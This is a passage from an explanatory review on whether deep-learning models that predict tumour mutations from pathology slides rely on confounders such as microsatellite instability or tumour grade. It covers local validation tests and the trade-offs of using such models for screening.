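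In Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, about a fifth of the colorectal tumours have a mutation in the gene BRAF. Many of these also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. The well-known visible signs of MSI are many lymphocytes among the tumour cells, pools of mucus, and tumour cells growing in solid sheets instead of glands.

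Gustav and colleagues trained a transformer on 731 patients to predict many genetic alterations at once and tested it on 645 patients from two other cohorts. The AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. The test patients divide as follows:

| | With MSI | Without MSI |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutated | 96 | 39 |
| BRAF not mutated | 81 | 429 |

Predicting a BRAF mutation for every tumour with MSI, based only on the laboratory's MSI result, would detect 71% of the mutations and correctly identify 84% of the patients without one. Its AUC would be 0.78, the same as the model's.

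The match does not prove that the model detects only MSI. Gustav and colleagues report AUCs of 0.60 to 0.70 among patients without MSI and suggest that the model also picked up subtler patterns. But only 39 of the tumours without MSI have a BRAF mutation, so an AUC of 0.65 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.75. The additional signal could be fairly useful or close to nothing.

They also trained a version of the model without MSI labels. The AUC for BRAF fell only from 0.83 to 0.82 in one test cohort and from 0.77 to 0.76 in the other. A model can therefore still use the visible signs of a related marker that was left out of the training labels, because the association is still in the images.

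The heatmaps would not have revealed this. Gustav and colleagues reviewed them for 25 patients and found that they mostly highlighted tumour and rarely the pen marks present on most slides. One of these tumours had MSI but no BRAF mutation. The model correctly scored it 0.99 for MSI but wrongly scored it 0.95 for BRAF, and the two heatmaps highlighted similar parts of the tumour. The patches most relevant to the BRAF prediction showed mucus, solid growth and many lymphocytes, all typical of MSI. The BRAF heatmap would pass a comparison with a pathologist's tumour outline. The model would probably also pass a removal test, because removing the tumour removes the signs of MSI along with any signs of BRAF mutation.

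Gustav and colleagues call these shared signs "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", because MSI and the mutations that accompany it shape the tissue together. This describes the biology fairly, and relying on the shared signs may be acceptable for some uses, but not for choosing a treatment. Dawood and colleagues point out that MSI predicts a response to immune checkpoint inhibitors, while doctors use drugs that block BRAF and related signals to treat tumours with the common BRAF mutation V600E. A model that cannot tell the two markers apart could lead doctors to choose the wrong drug.

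### Comparing predictions with the measured location of a mutation

Stratified testing works only for variables that someone has recorded. Another approach uses tumours in which some regions carry a mutation and others don't. If a model distinguishes these regions within one slide, it cannot be doing so by using the hospital, the scanner or the patient's age, because those are the same for every region.

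This test requires measuring the mutation locally. One way is laser capture microdissection, in which a laser cuts selected cells out of a tissue section so that a laboratory can analyse them separately. Shahamatdar and colleagues used it for lung adenocarcinoma in *Deceptive learning in histopathology* (2024). They trained networks to distinguish tumours with a mutation in the gene KRAS from those with a mutation in EGFR. The networks did better than chance on ordinary slides but failed on a microdissected test set. Shahamatdar and colleagues concluded that the networks had relied on an association between the mutations and the cancer's histological subtypes (its growth patterns). By contrast, they found that networks trained to detect tumour tissue learnt trustworthy strategies.

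An antibody stain can also locate a mutation if the mutation changes a protein that the stain can show. Acosta, Panwar and colleagues (2022), in *Intratumoral resolution of driver gene mutation heterogeneity in renal cancer using deep learning*, matched such stains to H&E images of kidney cancer. They trained models on a cohort of 1,282 to predict the status of three genes within the tissue. The models did best on BAP1, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 on held-out data, 0.77 to 0.84 on independent groups of patients, and 0.80 on human tumours grown in mice.

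The kidney results are good evidence that at least one mutation leaves local traces in H&E images that a network can detect. These models were trained on local labels, so the results do not show that a model trained only on one label per patient would detect the same traces. A local test also does not exclude every confounder. If the part of a tumour that has lost BAP1 also has a higher grade than the rest, a model could separate the two parts by grade. Comparing regions of equal grade within the same tumour would combine the strengths of both tests.

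### When a confounded model can still help with screening

A screening model only has to select patients for laboratory testing, and it can do this with any feature that reliably accompanies the mutation. Dawood and colleagues accept this use if a laboratory confirms the result, but they reject current models as replacements for molecular tests.

*Predicting EGFR mutational status from pathology images using a real-world dataset* (Pao, Biggs and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a model in lung cancer patients, 15% of whom had an EGFR mutation. Of the patients the model flagged, 41% had the mutation, and of those it cleared, 95.4% did not. For comparison, clearing every patient without looking at a slide would be right for 85% of them. Out of 1,000 patients, the model would flag about 286, of whom 117 have the mutation, and clear 714, of whom 33 have it. A laboratory that used the model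 for screening and tested only the flagged patients would do 71% fewer tests but miss 22% of the mutations.

A newer model for the same mutation did well in a silent trial, in which a model processes new patients' slides without affecting their care (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*). The review *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* gives the model's AUC in the trial as 0.89 and reports that it could reduce the need for rapid molecular tests by up to 43% while maintaining diagnostic standards. Skipping a rapid test does little harm if full sequencing follows, because sequencing will find the mutations the model missed, but if the model's negative result is final, patients whose mutations it missed may go without a treatment that could help them.

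A confounded model's misses are also concentrated in one group. If a hospital used the signs of MSI to decide whom to test for BRAF, it would not test 468 of the 645 colorectal patients, and about 92% of those would have no mutation. But the 39 patients it missed, 29% of everyone with a BRAF mutation, would all be patients without MSI. They would lose the chance of a BRAF drug, and the lack of MSI also makes them poor candidates for checkpoint inhibitors.

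Lowering the threshold is the usual way to catch missed cases, but it works only if the model can rank patients within the group whose cases it misses. In the example with 200 patients, the grade-only model gives all 100 low-grade tumours the same score, so the hospital would have to test all 200 patients to catch the 20 low-grade tumours with mutations.

The association must also hold at the hospital that uses the model. If only half of the mutated tumours at another hospital were high-grade, the grade-only model would miss 50% of the mutations there instead of 20%. If every patient already has a recorded grade or MSI result, a model that only reproduces it adds nothing to the decision about whom to test.

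A hospital can check these conditions by sequencing a random sample of the tumours the model cleared and counting missed mutations separately for each grade or MSI status. An average over all cleared patients could look acceptable even if the model missed nearly every mutation in the smaller group.
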